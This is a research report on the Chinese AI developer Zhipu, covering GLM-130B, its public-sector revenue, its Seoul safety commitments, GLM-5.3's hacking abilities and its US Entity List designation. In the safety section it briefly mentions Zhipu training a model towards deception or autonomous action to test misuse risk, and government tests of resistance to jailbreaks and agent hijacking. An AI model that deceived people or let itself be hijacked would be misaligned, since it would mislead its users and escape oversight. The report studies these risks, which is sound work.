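The sum still equals e, so the model's output doesn't change, but only a tenth of the correction gets through. After that, the final run became unstable only three times. Some failures were ordinary bugs. One trial ran for a week before the team found that different parts of the model were receiving mismatched inputs and answers.

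| Test | GLM-130B | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU: exam questions in 57 subjects, after five examples | 44.8% | 43.9% |
| LAMBADA: last word of a passage | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| BIG-bench-lite: 24 varied tasks, no examples | 13.3 | 4.4 |
| BIG-bench-lite, after three examples | 15.1 | 13.2 |

These results from Zeng and colleagues support little more than the claim that GLM-130B matched the original GPT-3 with fewer parameters, two years later. Less than one point separates the two models on MMLU, where random guessing would give 25%. GLM-130B's lead on LAMBADA depends on reading in both directions, and a left-to-right version was only comparable to GPT-3. Its large lead on BIG-bench-lite mostly disappears when the models are given three examples, and Zeng and colleagues suspect that the instruction tasks in its training gave it an advantage when there were no examples.

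Zeng and colleagues made GLM-130B more practical to run by compressing each weight from sixteen bits to four, which cut the memory requirement to about 70 gigabytes with almost no loss of accuracy. The model could then run on four RTX 3090s, graphics cards sold to consumers for gaming.

GLM-130B's developers called it open source, but its licence was more restrictive than that term suggests. As recorded by ScanCode LicenseDB, the licence allowed only non-commercial research and ruled out "any commercial, military, or illegal purposes". Users also had to refrain from acts that might undermine China's national security and national unity. Ding and Xiao note that prospective users had to apply and state their background and intended use. The ban on military use is relevant to the later US accusation but proves little, because it applied to people who downloaded the model and not to its owners.

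### How much of the method is left

GLM-130B already differed somewhat from the 2021 recipe. In its blank-filling training, only 30% of the sequences had short gaps in the middle. The other 70% kept only the opening of a text, and the model had to write the rest. This is close to what GPT does, except that GLM-130B could read the opening in both directions. The team also replaced the double position numbers with a standard one-dimensional scheme.

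Zhipu kept the name GLM for its later models, including those released since 2025, but it is unclear whether their training still includes filling in blanks. Probably little of that training survives, given the direction the team had taken by 2022 and the fact that chatbots and coding assistants mostly need to continue a text.

### University, institute and company

The author lists and acknowledgements of the two GLM papers show who supplied what, and how the balance changed within about a year.

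| | GLM method (2021) | GLM-130B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua | Six of seven authors | 16 of 18 authors, the original idea, most of the model's code and training |
| BAAI | Five authors, who were also at Tsinghua, and funding | No listed authors; its text collection supplied most of the Chinese data |
| Zhipu | No role mentioned | Three authors, one also at Tsinghua; chips, funding, help with testing and a demonstration website |
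| National Natural Science Foundation | One grant | The same grant and a second one |

The method behind Zhipu's models therefore came from publicly funded research at a state university and a state-backed institute. Zhipu joined when the work became expensive. According to Zeng and colleagues, no organisation had been willing to sponsor such a big project and give the result away until Zhipu provided the computing cluster on 26 April 2022. Ding and Xiao list BAAI among the developers of GLM-130B, but BAAI's only visible contribution is the data.

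The listed affiliations understate how closely Tsinghua and Zhipu overlapped. Tang, who led the project, signed only as a Tsinghua professor, although he had co-founded Zhipu, the project's sponsor. Both lead authors, Aohan Zeng and Xiao Liu, did part of the work as interns at Zhipu, as did Zhengxiao Du, who was first author on the 2021 paper. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, was one of the technical advisers. Zhipu paid for the computing, its founders helped run the project, and Tsinghua students did much of the work.

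The arrangement outlasted GLM-130B. The technical report on the models that followed, *ChatGLM* (2024), still thanks the staff of both Zhipu and Tsinghua.

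## Government bodies and state enterprises as customers, 2022 to 2025

In 2022, the first year for which it has published accounts, Zhipu had revenue of 57.4 million yuan and earned 95.5% of it from on-premises deployment. Its third-largest customer, a government agency that draws up Beijing's science and technology policy, accounted for 6.5 million yuan, or 11.4% of revenue. Zhipu didn't name the agency, but the description fits the city's science commission, which had helped to establish BAAI.

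### Why public bodies want the model on their own machines

ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, a newsletter article on the two companies' listing documents, gives privacy as the reason public-sector clients prefer to install models on their own systems. A city office that used an API to answer staff questions about case files, for example, would have to send parts of those files to the provider. A customer can also adapt an installed model to its own records without sending them to anyone.

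According to a comparison by the brokerage KGI (2026), a customer that installs the model needs its own servers, which are expensive upfront, and engineers to maintain the system, but it pays no fee per token. An API customer needs no hardware and leaves maintenance to the provider. Installation therefore makes most sense for a large organisation with a data centre and steady demand, such as a telecoms operator or a big city's administration. A small office that asks a few questions a day would probably pay less for an API, so if it chooses installation, it is likely doing so for confidentiality.

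KGI treats this as a difference between the two countries' industries. It says US developers mainly sell closed models through the cloud to large enterprises, while Chinese developers combine open models with private installations and serve smaller companies and government clients.

None of this explains why a public body would choose Zhipu in particular. Zhipu argues that some customers don't want to depend on a big internet company, especially one that competes with them in another business. But state buyers had other choices, including iFlytek, which is partly state-owned and had 9.4% of the Chinese market for large language models in 2024, compared with 6.6% for Zhipu, according to ChinaTalk.

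### From tender to acceptance

Chinese public bodies generally have to invite bids for large purchases, and suppliers compete on price and the quality of their proposals. The winner may be a systems integrator, a firm that combines hardware and software from several suppliers into one system. In that case Zhipu's customer is the integrator, and Zhipu's accounts don't show who uses the model.

With a new customer, Zhipu first finds out what data the model will work with, how good the data are and which security rules apply. It also asks whether the customer wants help with one task or several, since this affects how large a model the customer needs. The cheapest way to then adapt the model is to write standing instructions for it. Fine-tuning goes further by training the model on examples of the customer's work, such as past questions with approved answers. Zhipu can also continue the model's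 general training on a large collection of the customer's documents.

The price covers the models, any computing hardware and deployment. Customers pay either once or annually. They receive a right to use the model, while Zhipu keeps the intellectual property. Contracts usually run for a year, and Zhipu typically adds a warranty of one to three years with free technical support.

The last step is acceptance, when the customer confirms that it has received what it ordered. Zhipu records all of a project's revenue at that point, so a project that starts in March and is accepted in November adds nothing to first-half revenue. This makes Zhipu's half-year figures from this period hard to interpret. In 2024, on-premises revenue was 26.8 million yuan in the first half and 237.1 million in the second. In 2025, it was 161.8 million and then 372.2 million. Customers may have been hurrying to finish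 projects before their annual budgets expired, but Zhipu's rapid growth also accounts for some of the difference.

### What the installations earned

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, such as installers' wages and rented computing power. Those costs don't include developing the models.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-premises revenue (million yuan) | 54.8 | 112.6 | 263.9 | 534.0 |
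| On-premises share of all revenue | 95.5% | 90.4% | 84.5% | 73.7% |
| Gross margin, on-premises | 53.6% | 68.2% | 66.0% | 48.8% |
| Gross margin, API platform | 76.1% | 31.0% | 3.4% | 18.9% |

The API platform's 76.1% gross margin in 2022 is not very informative, because its revenue that year was only 2.6 million yuan. By 2024 the platform was barely covering its direct costs, and installations brought in 99% of Zhipu's gross profit that year and 88% in 2025.

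Installations also became less profitable in 2025. Knowledge Atlas Technology attributes the lower margin to the extra resources it needed to deliver what customers wanted. The fall came from general-purpose models, where the margin dropped from 69.6% to 47.0% as customers' demands became more varied. The margin on enterprise agents, which connect a model to a customer's documents and software so that it can carry out tasks, rose slightly to 52.3%.

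Project work is expensive to expand because every customer needs staff to install and maintain Zhipu's services. In 2024, wages for these staff made up 54% of the company's direct costs.

### The largest customers

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | First half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest customer's share of revenue | 15.4% | 14.7% | 19.0% | 11.0% |
| Five largest customers' share | 55.4% | 61.5% | 45.5% | 40.0% |

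Zhipu relied heavily on a few buyers, though less so as it grew. These buyers all bought installations, and none was among the top five customers in more than one period. Zhipu therefore had to replace its biggest customers every year, and no single buyer had lasting influence over it.

At least four of these twenty customers were public bodies or appear to have been state enterprises in China. The sums below are the revenue Zhipu recorded in the period, which may differ from the full contract price.

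| Customer | Period | Revenue (million yuan) | Share of Zhipu's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing science policy agency | 2022 | 6.5 | 11.4% |
| Public university in Shenzhen | 2024 | 31.0 | 9.9% |
| Research institute of a telecoms operator | 2024 | 14.3 | 4.6% |
| Ningxia branch of a telecoms operator | First half of 2025 | 19.0 | 9.9% |

Several of the others were integrators or general IT companies, which may have been buying for public clients. Zhipu describes its customers' businesses but seldom says what they bought. The largest customer of 2025 was in the business of art lessons, live-stream shopping and cultural tourism, which ChinaTalk mistakenly reports as the work it hired Zhipu to do.

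### What some of the projects did

Zhipu developed a model for managing public transport in one city. It monitors the flow of buses and estimates when they will arrive. Zhipu hasn't disclosed the city, the price or how accurate the estimates are. Ordinary software can predict a bus's arrival from its position and speed, so it isn't clear what a large model added. It may have let dispatchers search the traffic data in plain language, but that is a guess.

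A second municipal project is for maintaining roads and bridges. An inspection system collects images and their locations, and a vision model checks the images for structural hazards so that a person does not have to go through them one by one. Zhipu calls the identification precise but does not say how many defects the system found or missed.

This business was uneven. The Shenzhen university, for example, brought Zhipu 1.6 million yuan in 2022, 0.4 million in 2023 and 31.0 million in 2024, then nothing in the first half of 2025. The university paid on acceptance, and the 2024 jump looks like one large installation, though its purpose isn't public. Zhipu also bought between 0.7 million and 1.7 million yuan of research services from the university in each of these periods.

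ChinaTalk concludes that the customer in Ningxia, a region in north-western China, was "almost certainly" the local branch of China Telecom, a state-owned operator. It infers this, convincingly, from the parent company's registered capital and its listings in Shanghai and Hong Kong. The branch may have used the model itself or built it into services for its own customers, who could include public bodies in the region.

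The only project with a measured result was for a conglomerate with interests in banking and logistics. Zhipu built a model that answers bank employees' questions about new financial regulations. It says the model handles more than half of them automatically, but not how many of the answers were right. The conglomerate could be a state enterprise, since China has several state groups of this kind, but Zhipu's description doesn't identify the owner.

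### How much revenue came from the public sector

Zhipu has not published a total for government bodies and state enterprises. The closest figures come from ChinaTalk, which reports that telecoms companies accounted for 13.6% of on-premises revenue and other public-sector clients for 29.4%. ChinaTalk gives the period as the first nine months of 2025, but it was probably the first six, because the article's figure for Malaysia and Singapore, almost 18 million yuan, matches the one in Zhipu's accounts for the half-year to June.

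On that assumption, the two groups together made up 43% of 161.8 million yuan, or about 70 million. That was about 36% of Zhipu's total revenue of 190.9 million yuan in the half-year.

This estimate may be too high for the Chinese public sector. A Malaysian telecoms company, one of Zhipu's largest customers in the period, brought in 17.9 million yuan. It and the Ningxia branch together brought in 36.9 million, but 13.6% of on-premises revenue is only 22.0 million, so at least one of the two telecoms companies must be in a different category. If the 43% includes the Malaysian company, the domestic share falls to about 27%.

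The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out public bodies that used the API and may leave out state-owned banks, manufacturers and public clients who bought through an integrator. Recognisable public-sector customers in China probably accounted for between a quarter and somewhat more than a third of Zhipu's revenue in early 2025, with an unknown additional amount from the customers the estimate misses.

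For earlier years, only a minimum share of revenue from public customers is known. The Beijing agency alone accounted for 11.4% of revenue in 2022, and the university and the research institute together accounted for 14.5% in 2024. None of the five largest customers in 2023 is recognisably public, but Zhipu may have had many smaller public clients that year.

### Civil, police and military buyers

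All of the public-sector work described here is civil, covering buses, roads, science policy, a university and telecoms. None of the customers identified is a police force or military unit. But this work is only part of Zhipu's sales. Customers outside the top five accounted for 38% to 60% of revenue, depending on the period, and the integrators' own clients are unknown.

Some of Zhipu's products could be useful to the police. It offers manufacturers a system that reviews safety-camera footage for dangerous or rule-breaking behaviour, and a similar system could monitor a street. But this capability isn't evidence of a police contract, let alone of the military role that the US government alleges.

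### Dependence on the state or ordinary enterprise software

Chen writes in *Zhipu makes AI products using LLMs* that the company "relies heavily on government support" and warns that this carries risks. Zhipu's sales give this view some support. Public-sector customers provided a large part of its revenue and bought the type of product that earned nearly all of its gross profit, so a cut in public budgets would have hurt both.

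But Zhipu also sold much the same product to private companies. ChinaTalk lists the office software maker Kingsoft Office, the recruitment site Zhaopin.com and the dairy producer Mengniu among its clients. Selling to institutions was also normal in China, where they accounted for 4.7 billion of the 5.3 billion yuan spent on large language models in 2024. A city that buys software to inspect its bridges is an ordinary customer, even if its business is important to the supplier.

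The accounts support the second view, at least for customers. If public-sector installations earned the average margin in the first half of 2025, they produced about 41 million yuan in gross profit, less than 3% of the 1,595 million yuan Zhipu spent on research and development in those six months. Gross profit from all customers covered only 6%. Investors paid for almost all the rest, and Chen's worry is partly about them, since most of the 2 billion yuan Zhipu had raised that year came from government sources. Zhipu could have lost every public-sector customer and still developed its models, provided the investors stayed.

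Later results also suggest that any dependence on public-sector sales was temporary. A sharp shift towards cloud services drove a nearly 400% rise in revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Caixin's *Zhipu Revenue Rises Nearly 400% as Cloud Business Gains Ground* (2026).

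## The Seoul safety commitments of May 2024 and what Zhipu did afterwards

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory. "Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and the commitments concern the severe harm they might do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, also lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft as signatories.

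Britain and South Korea hosted the summit and collected the signatures. It is unclear who approached Zhipu, or whether officials in Beijing had to agree. China Daily's list of governments that adopted the summit's political declaration does not include China, so Zhipu's signature was not part of a wider Chinese commitment. A Reuters story, published in The Financial Express as *AI summit secures safety commitments from 16 cos* (2024), described Zhipu as backed by Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and Xiaomi, none of which signed.

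The UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) listed more signatories by 7 February 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's best-known developers, had not signed by June 2026.

### What the companies promised

The text's eight numbered commitments spell out three outcomes: companies manage the risks of their models, are accountable for doing so, and are open about it.

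For example, under the first commitment, a company worried about hacking tests how well a new model can break into computers before releasing it. Under the second, it has already set a threshold for intolerable risk. It might decide that a model crosses the threshold if it can break into well-defended networks without human help and safeguards don't reduce the risk. Under the third, the company explains how it will stay below the threshold, for instance by blocking some requests and protecting unreleased parameters from theft.

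The fourth commitment covers a model that reaches the risk threshold anyway. The company may continue only if it judges that safeguards would bring the remaining risk back below the threshold. If safeguards can't do that, it promises to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The other four commitments cover organisation and openness. The company agrees to keep investing in this work (fifth), assign people and resources to it (sixth), publish how it is carrying out the work (seventh), and explain what part outsiders play in judging the risks (eighth). It may withhold details that would increase the danger or reveal too much commercially valuable information.

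All signatories promised to publish a safety framework covering these points before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. This was the only promise with a deadline, so it is the easiest to check.

Under the commitments, a company's home government can also help set the thresholds, and the company should share with it, "as appropriate", details that are too sensitive to publish. Zhipu's home government is China's, so Britain and South Korea, which issued the text, were encouraging Zhipu to discuss its most dangerous models with Beijing, just as they were encouraging OpenAI to talk to Washington.

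### Why nobody can enforce it

The commitments are voluntary and come with no regulator, inspections or fines. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classes the document as a private-sector proposal that nobody has enacted. Each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them, so a company with very lax thresholds could keep every promise. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who welcomed the signing, said in the same press release that it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

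There was already reason to doubt voluntary commitments. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in England, four large developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary promises were enough, and the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

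No binding national rule in China explicitly addresses the severe risks covered at Seoul, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly comparison of AI companies. Chinese law does require Zhipu to remove unlawful content that its models produce, retrain the models where necessary and report the matter to the authorities. A draft standard from Shanghai mentions biological weapons, deception and self-replication, but it isn't binding.

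### Zhipu's record, item by item

Zhipu missed the Paris deadline. When the institute surveyed companies in spring 2026, Zhipu described its status as "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". It is unclear whether Zhipu has published one since June 2026.

| Commitment | Zhipu's record |
|---|---|
| 1. Assess risks | No dangerous-capability tests in the GLM-5 report; hacking scores and a safety review for GLM-5.3 |
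| 2. Set thresholds | None published by June 2026 |
| 3. Explain safeguards | Filters and protection against misuse; restricted access to GLM-5.3's hacking functions |
| 4. Say what happens at a threshold | Reports having an emergency plan, but had published no rule for stopping by June 2026 |
| 5. Keep investing | A Safety Center with more than ten technical staff |
| 6. Assign responsibility | Reports a named commander for incidents; no published governance structure by June 2026 |
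| 7. Be open to the public | No framework by June 2026, but full survey answers |
| 8. Explain the role of outsiders | Security partners received GLM-5.3 early; their say over its release is unclear |

Zhipu's technical report for its February 2026 flagship model, *GLM-5* (2026), describes at length how the company trained the model to work as an agent. The only result on dangerous capabilities that the institute found in the report was a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find security flaws in real open-source software. Zhipu presented the score as an achievement and drew no conclusion about risk from it.

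Zhipu's survey answers suggest that it does more than it publishes. It reported that it had rehearsed an emergency in the past year and could return a model to an earlier version worldwide within twelve hours. It also said it had trained a model towards deception or autonomous action to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. Such tests matter for a company that releases open weights, because anyone can download and retrain its models. The institute had no way to verify these answers. Withdrawing a model from Zhipu's own servers would also not affect copies that others have downloaded.

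Zhipu also said that a written policy requires it to tell a regulator if a model exceeds its "unacceptable-risk" threshold. If so, it already has some kind of threshold, and the authorities would learn of a breach but the public might not. This is partly consistent with the Seoul commitments, which allowed for confidential reports to home governments, but the companies had also promised to publish their thresholds. Asked about a separate plan for keeping very advanced AI under control, Zhipu said it had an internal one but had not published it because the field was changing fast and much was uncertain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published frameworks despite facing the same uncertainty.

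### The delayed release of GLM-5.3

In August 2026 Zhipu did something close to what it had promised at Seoul. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for about two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Zhipu gave selected security partners access first and planned to limit the most sensitive functions to verified users. Baptista and Chen, writing for Reuters, quoted an observer who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying open weights.

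Zhipu had trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws, and in the company's own tests it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly above Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model's ability to attack the flaws it found grew more than Zhipu had intended. On ExploitBench, which measures attacks on hardened software, it scored 54.4%, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 but below Mythos 5's 78.0%.

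Zhipu announced an approximate release date before the review was over, which suggests it expected to publish the weights whatever the partners found. It published no threshold, so outsiders could not tell what result would have stopped the release. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, was online by early September, so the delay was probably about as short as planned. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models and have set no end date for that requirement.

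OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned three days after the announcement that open models with these skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". His company sells a competing closed product, but the concern is reasonable. American and British government testers had found in July that Kimi K3, a rival Chinese open model, never managed the most severe kind of attack in 41 ExploitBench tasks. That is only limited reassurance about GLM-5.3, which scored far higher than Kimi K3's 32.2% on the same benchmark.

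GLM-5.3 also has defensive uses. Working with Chinese security teams, Zhipu used it to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, according to baeke.info (2026), a technology news site. Zhipu keeps a public ledger of them, and at that point had disclosed 53 and withheld details of the other 2,383. Withholding details is normal while developers fix their software, but it means that Zhipu and its partners know of many flaws that most users don't. It isn't clear whether any Chinese government body has access to the withheld details.

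### Outside grades and tests

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For its index, it collects public evidence on 37 indicators in six areas and sends companies a survey. Seven outside experts then grade the companies in the areas they know best, and the institute averages the grades. The July 2026 edition covers evidence up to 3 June, so it leaves out GLM-5.3. The earlier grades come from the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

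| Area | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D+ | F |
| Current harms | D | C- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- |
| Existential safety | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D | F |
| Information sharing | C- | D |
| Overall (out of 4.3) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |

Zhipu came fifth of nine companies in July, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Its lead over Alibaba was 0.01 points, which is not meaningful with a panel this small. The best overall grade was a C+.

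The reviewers considered Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers and credited it for its emergency planning. They also thought its rating mostly reflected Chinese regulation, and one called leaving the most serious risks to government guidance "complete passivity".

These grades measure disclosure more than safety. A careful company that publishes nothing would score badly, and the institute says it can't easily separate poor transparency from poor practice. The institute also has a stake in some of the results, since answering its survey and endorsing its statement on superintelligence both count as indicators. Zhipu did both and still received a D for information sharing.

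Direct tests of the models avoid some of these problems. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop attacks on software and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did. But it was possibly better than other Chinese open models at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and attempts to hijack it while it worked as an agent. CAISI is not a disinterested judge, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which put Zhipu on the Entity List, but it did report results in Zhipu's favour.

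### Other pledges

In December 2024 Zhipu also signed a set of Chinese AI Safety Commitments, as did DeepSeek and Alibaba. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute under the industry ministry, published them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute, found their language similar to that of the Seoul commitments. Under both, companies promise to attack their own models to find weaknesses, be open about what the models can and can't do, and set up staff structures for safety.

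The Chinese text appears to be less demanding on severe risks. In the passages that the Future of Life Institute quotes, companies should "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines" and assess the abuse of AI in high-risk settings. The passages have no equivalent of the Seoul promise to abandon a model. One of the institute's reviewers dismissed such commitments as "generic".

At Seoul, Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, spoke of a "crucial responsibility" to keep artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, in line with human values. In October 2025 he signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until scientists broadly agree that it can be made safe and the public supports it. No other chief executive of the nine companies in the July index had signed. The company rarely discusses such dangers, although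 the institute notes that Tang Jie has also acknowledged the need to prepare for them.

### A real step or diplomacy

The first evidence that Zhipu signed the commitments for diplomatic reasons is that it missed their only deadline, which was for publishing a safety framework. In February 2026, it also released a flagship model without publishing the kind of risk assessment it had promised. Signing placed Zhipu beside OpenAI and Google without requiring anything of it immediately, and gave the summit's hosts a Chinese signatory. If Zhipu hoped for goodwill in Washington, signing didn't prevent the US from adding it to the Entity List eight months later.

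Zhipu arguably took a real step by accepting a public standard by which outsiders can now judge it. DeepSeek and Alibaba made no promises at Seoul that they could have broken. Zhipu also answered the institute's questions about its failings, which neither of them did, and its delay of GLM-5.3 had at least a small commercial cost.

Five of the seven Seoul signatories in the July index had published a framework, so a general failure of the scheme does not explain why Zhipu had not. Some other signatories also fell short. Mistral, a French company, had published no framework by June 2026 either, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that several American developers had weakened theirs.

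Zhipu's signature looks more like diplomacy in the first two years, when it had little visible effect. The GLM-5.3 delay is better evidence that Zhipu changed its practice, but the Seoul commitments may not have caused it. Baptista and Chen note that Zhipu's announcement echoed the language Anthropic used for its limited release of Mythos. Zhipu may simply have followed a competitor's example once its own model had become good at hacking.

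## The US Entity List designation of January 2025

The rule that put Zhipu on the Entity List took effect on 16 January 2025, four days before Joe Biden left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, published it in the Federal Register. The rule is less than four pages long, much of it names and addresses.

### How a company gets on the list

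BIS can add a company to the Entity List if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, is doing so, or poses a significant risk of doing so. It doesn't have to show that the company broke any law or has already acted against those interests. American courts use the phrase "specific and articulable facts" for police stops, where an officer must be able to give reasons for a suspicion but needs less evidence than for an arrest.

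The End-User Review Committee decides which companies to add to the Entity List and which to remove. The Commerce Department chairs it, the departments of State, Defense and Energy are the other regular members, and the Treasury joins where appropriate. The committee can add a company by majority vote, but removing one or changing its entry requires a unanimous vote, so any one member can block a removal.

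US agencies normally publish a proposed rule and invite comments before they adopt it. Export control law exempts BIS from this, and BIS also relied on a general exemption for military and foreign affairs. Zhipu therefore had no formal chance to answer the accusation beforehand. A practical argument for the secrecy is that a company with a few months' warning could stockpile the goods it was about to lose access to. BIS allowed goods already in transit on 16 January to arrive under the old rules until 18 February.

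### The ten companies

| Company on the list | Location |
|---|---|
| Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology | Haidian, Beijing |
| Beijing Lingxin Intelligent Technology | Haidian, Beijing |
| Beijing Yuanyin Intelligent Technology | Dongcheng and Haidian, Beijing |
| Beijing Zhipu Future Technology | Haidian, Beijing |
| Beijing Zhipu Linghang Technology | Economic and Technological Development Zone, Beijing |
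| Beijing Zhipu Qingyan Technology | Mentougou, Beijing |
| Hangzhou Zhipu Huazhang Technology | Xiaoshan, Hangzhou |
| Nanjing Zhihu Information Technology | Jiangbei, Nanjing |
| Shanghai Zhipu Huanyu Technology | Free trade zone, Shanghai |
| Shenzhen Zhipu Future Technology | Nanshan, Shenzhen |

The first company in the table is Zhipu itself. Zhipu bought Lingxin in 2023. Four of the ten companies have addresses in the same building on Zhongguancun East Road, and two of those share a room.

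The committee gave the same reason for all ten entities: their AI research advances China's military modernization. It didn't distinguish between the parent company, which trains the models, and a subsidiary in Nanjing or Shenzhen that might only sell them.

The aliases in Zhipu's entry don't include "Z.ai", a brand that didn't exist yet. The restrictions still apply despite the company's later change of English name, because they attach to the company itself. But an exporter who searches the January 2025 entries only for "Z.AI Co., Ltd." would find no match.

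### What needs a licence

Exporters need a licence to supply Zhipu with any item "subject to the EAR". An item can be a product, software or technology (the know-how for making or using something).

American origin is the simplest way for an item to fall under the EAR, and the item stays covered after it is exported. A dealer in Dubai, for example, needs a US licence to sell Zhipu an American network card that left the United States years ago.

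A foreign product can also be subject to the EAR because of its American content. For sales to China, the usual limit on controlled American content is 25% of the product's value. A $10,000 server sold to China by a Malaysian company would be subject to the EAR if it contained $3,000 of controlled American parts, but not if it contained $2,000, unless another rule applied.

The foreign direct product rule covers some goods that contain no American parts but were made with certain American technology, software or equipment. This matters a great deal for chips because factories around the world depend on American tools. One of the rule's several versions covers powerful AI chips in general. Another covers a much wider range of goods but applies only to companies with a special mark on the Entity List.

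Zhipu doesn't have this mark, but Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, does, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), published on the same day. If a Taiwanese factory used American machines to make a fairly ordinary chip, the factory could need a US licence to sell the chip to Sophgo but not to Zhipu. So although BIS applied a presumption of denial to both companies, it restricted Sophgo's access to more foreign goods.

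The EAR generally don't cover software and technology that anyone can obtain freely, so Zhipu's engineers can still download open-source American programming tools, read American research papers and study American companies' open-weight models.

### Three purchases

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed Zhipu, the decision made almost no difference to whether the company could buy Nvidia's H100, then one of the main chips for training large models. According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even to a subsidiary abroad. Zhipu and its Chinese rivals therefore already needed a licence to buy H100s, even through an office in Singapore.

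The listing made a larger difference for weaker chips. In January 2025 Nvidia was still selling Chinese customers the H20, which it had designed to stay within US export limits. The listing cut Zhipu off from that supply about three months before the US government began to require licences for H20 sales to any customer in China.

In January 2026, the listing again put Zhipu at a disadvantage to Chinese developers that aren't on the list. A rule published in the Federal Register that month replaced the presumption of denial for exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 with case-by-case review, if applicants met certain conditions. But an exporter has to satisfy both the rule for the chip and the rule for the customer, and Zhipu's own entry still carries a presumption of denial.

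The effect of the listing is clearest for ordinary software. A Californian company can usually sell a basic database program to a Chinese business without a licence, because the program isn't sensitive. If the buyer is Zhipu, the seller needs a licence for the download and probably for later updates, and BIS will presumably refuse to grant one. The rules are less clear if Zhipu only uses the program through a web browser, because BIS has traditionally not treated access to online software as an export. Many sellers would probably refuse Zhipu anyway, since one subscription isn't worth the legal risk. Zhipu can replace most such programs with Chinese or open-source ones, so this part of the listing probably does the company little serious harm.

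If a Malaysian company legally bought 1,000 H100s and rented them to Zhipu over the internet, the chips would never leave Malaysia. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, told Congress that "physical export controls" don't apply to this kind of access, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). For nearly two years after its listing, Zhipu could apparently rent large numbers of American chips remotely, even though it would have struggled to license an American database program.

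| What the company wants | Chinese developer not on the Entity List | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100s | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Nvidia H20s in January 2025 | No licence needed | Presumption of denial |
| Nvidia H200s since January 2026 | Case-by-case review, on conditions | Presumption of denial |
| Ordinary American software | Usually no licence needed | Presumption of denial |
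| Rented chips abroad, before 19 November 2026 | Usually no licence needed | Usually no licence needed |
| Large amounts of rented computing abroad, since then | Data centre needs a licence, case-by-case review | The same, though its listing may count against it |

### What the listing leaves alone

The Entity List restricts exports to Zhipu, so Americans can still download GLM models, build products with them and pay for Zhipu's API. The listing doesn't freeze the company's assets or stop Americans from buying its shares. Whether they can do so depends on the Treasury's outbound investment rule.

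Programmers commonly use the API to help fix bugs, which usually means sending Zhipu part of the program. If this is an American company's unpublished code, it may be software or technology subject to the EAR, and sending it to Zhipu's servers could count as an export to a listed company. Programmers can avoid the problem by downloading the model and running it locally, because Zhipu then receives nothing.

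### The evidence on military ties

The committee's accusation could mean that Zhipu did something for China's armed forces, such as selling them a model or joining a weapons project. It could also mean that Zhipu improves Chinese AI and that the armed forces will eventually benefit.

The wording fits the broader meaning better, because "development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research" describes what every large AI company does. BIS was more specific about other companies on the same day. It accused Sophgo of supplying Chinese public security agencies and posing a risk of diverting goods to Huawei. It accused Beijing Keyi Hongyuan, which it listed in the same rule as Zhipu, of helping to develop chip-making technology that would lead to chips for military use. BIS could have written that Zhipu had a military customer without naming the customer. Even that might have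 exposed a source, but the simpler explanation is that the committee's case didn't depend on a customer.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since used the broader argument openly. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a BIS rule that applies to all Chinese companies, warned of models "capable of supporting military- and intelligence-related activities", such as weapons development and cyber-espionage. By this standard, the threat comes from a model's capabilities, regardless of who its developer's customers are.

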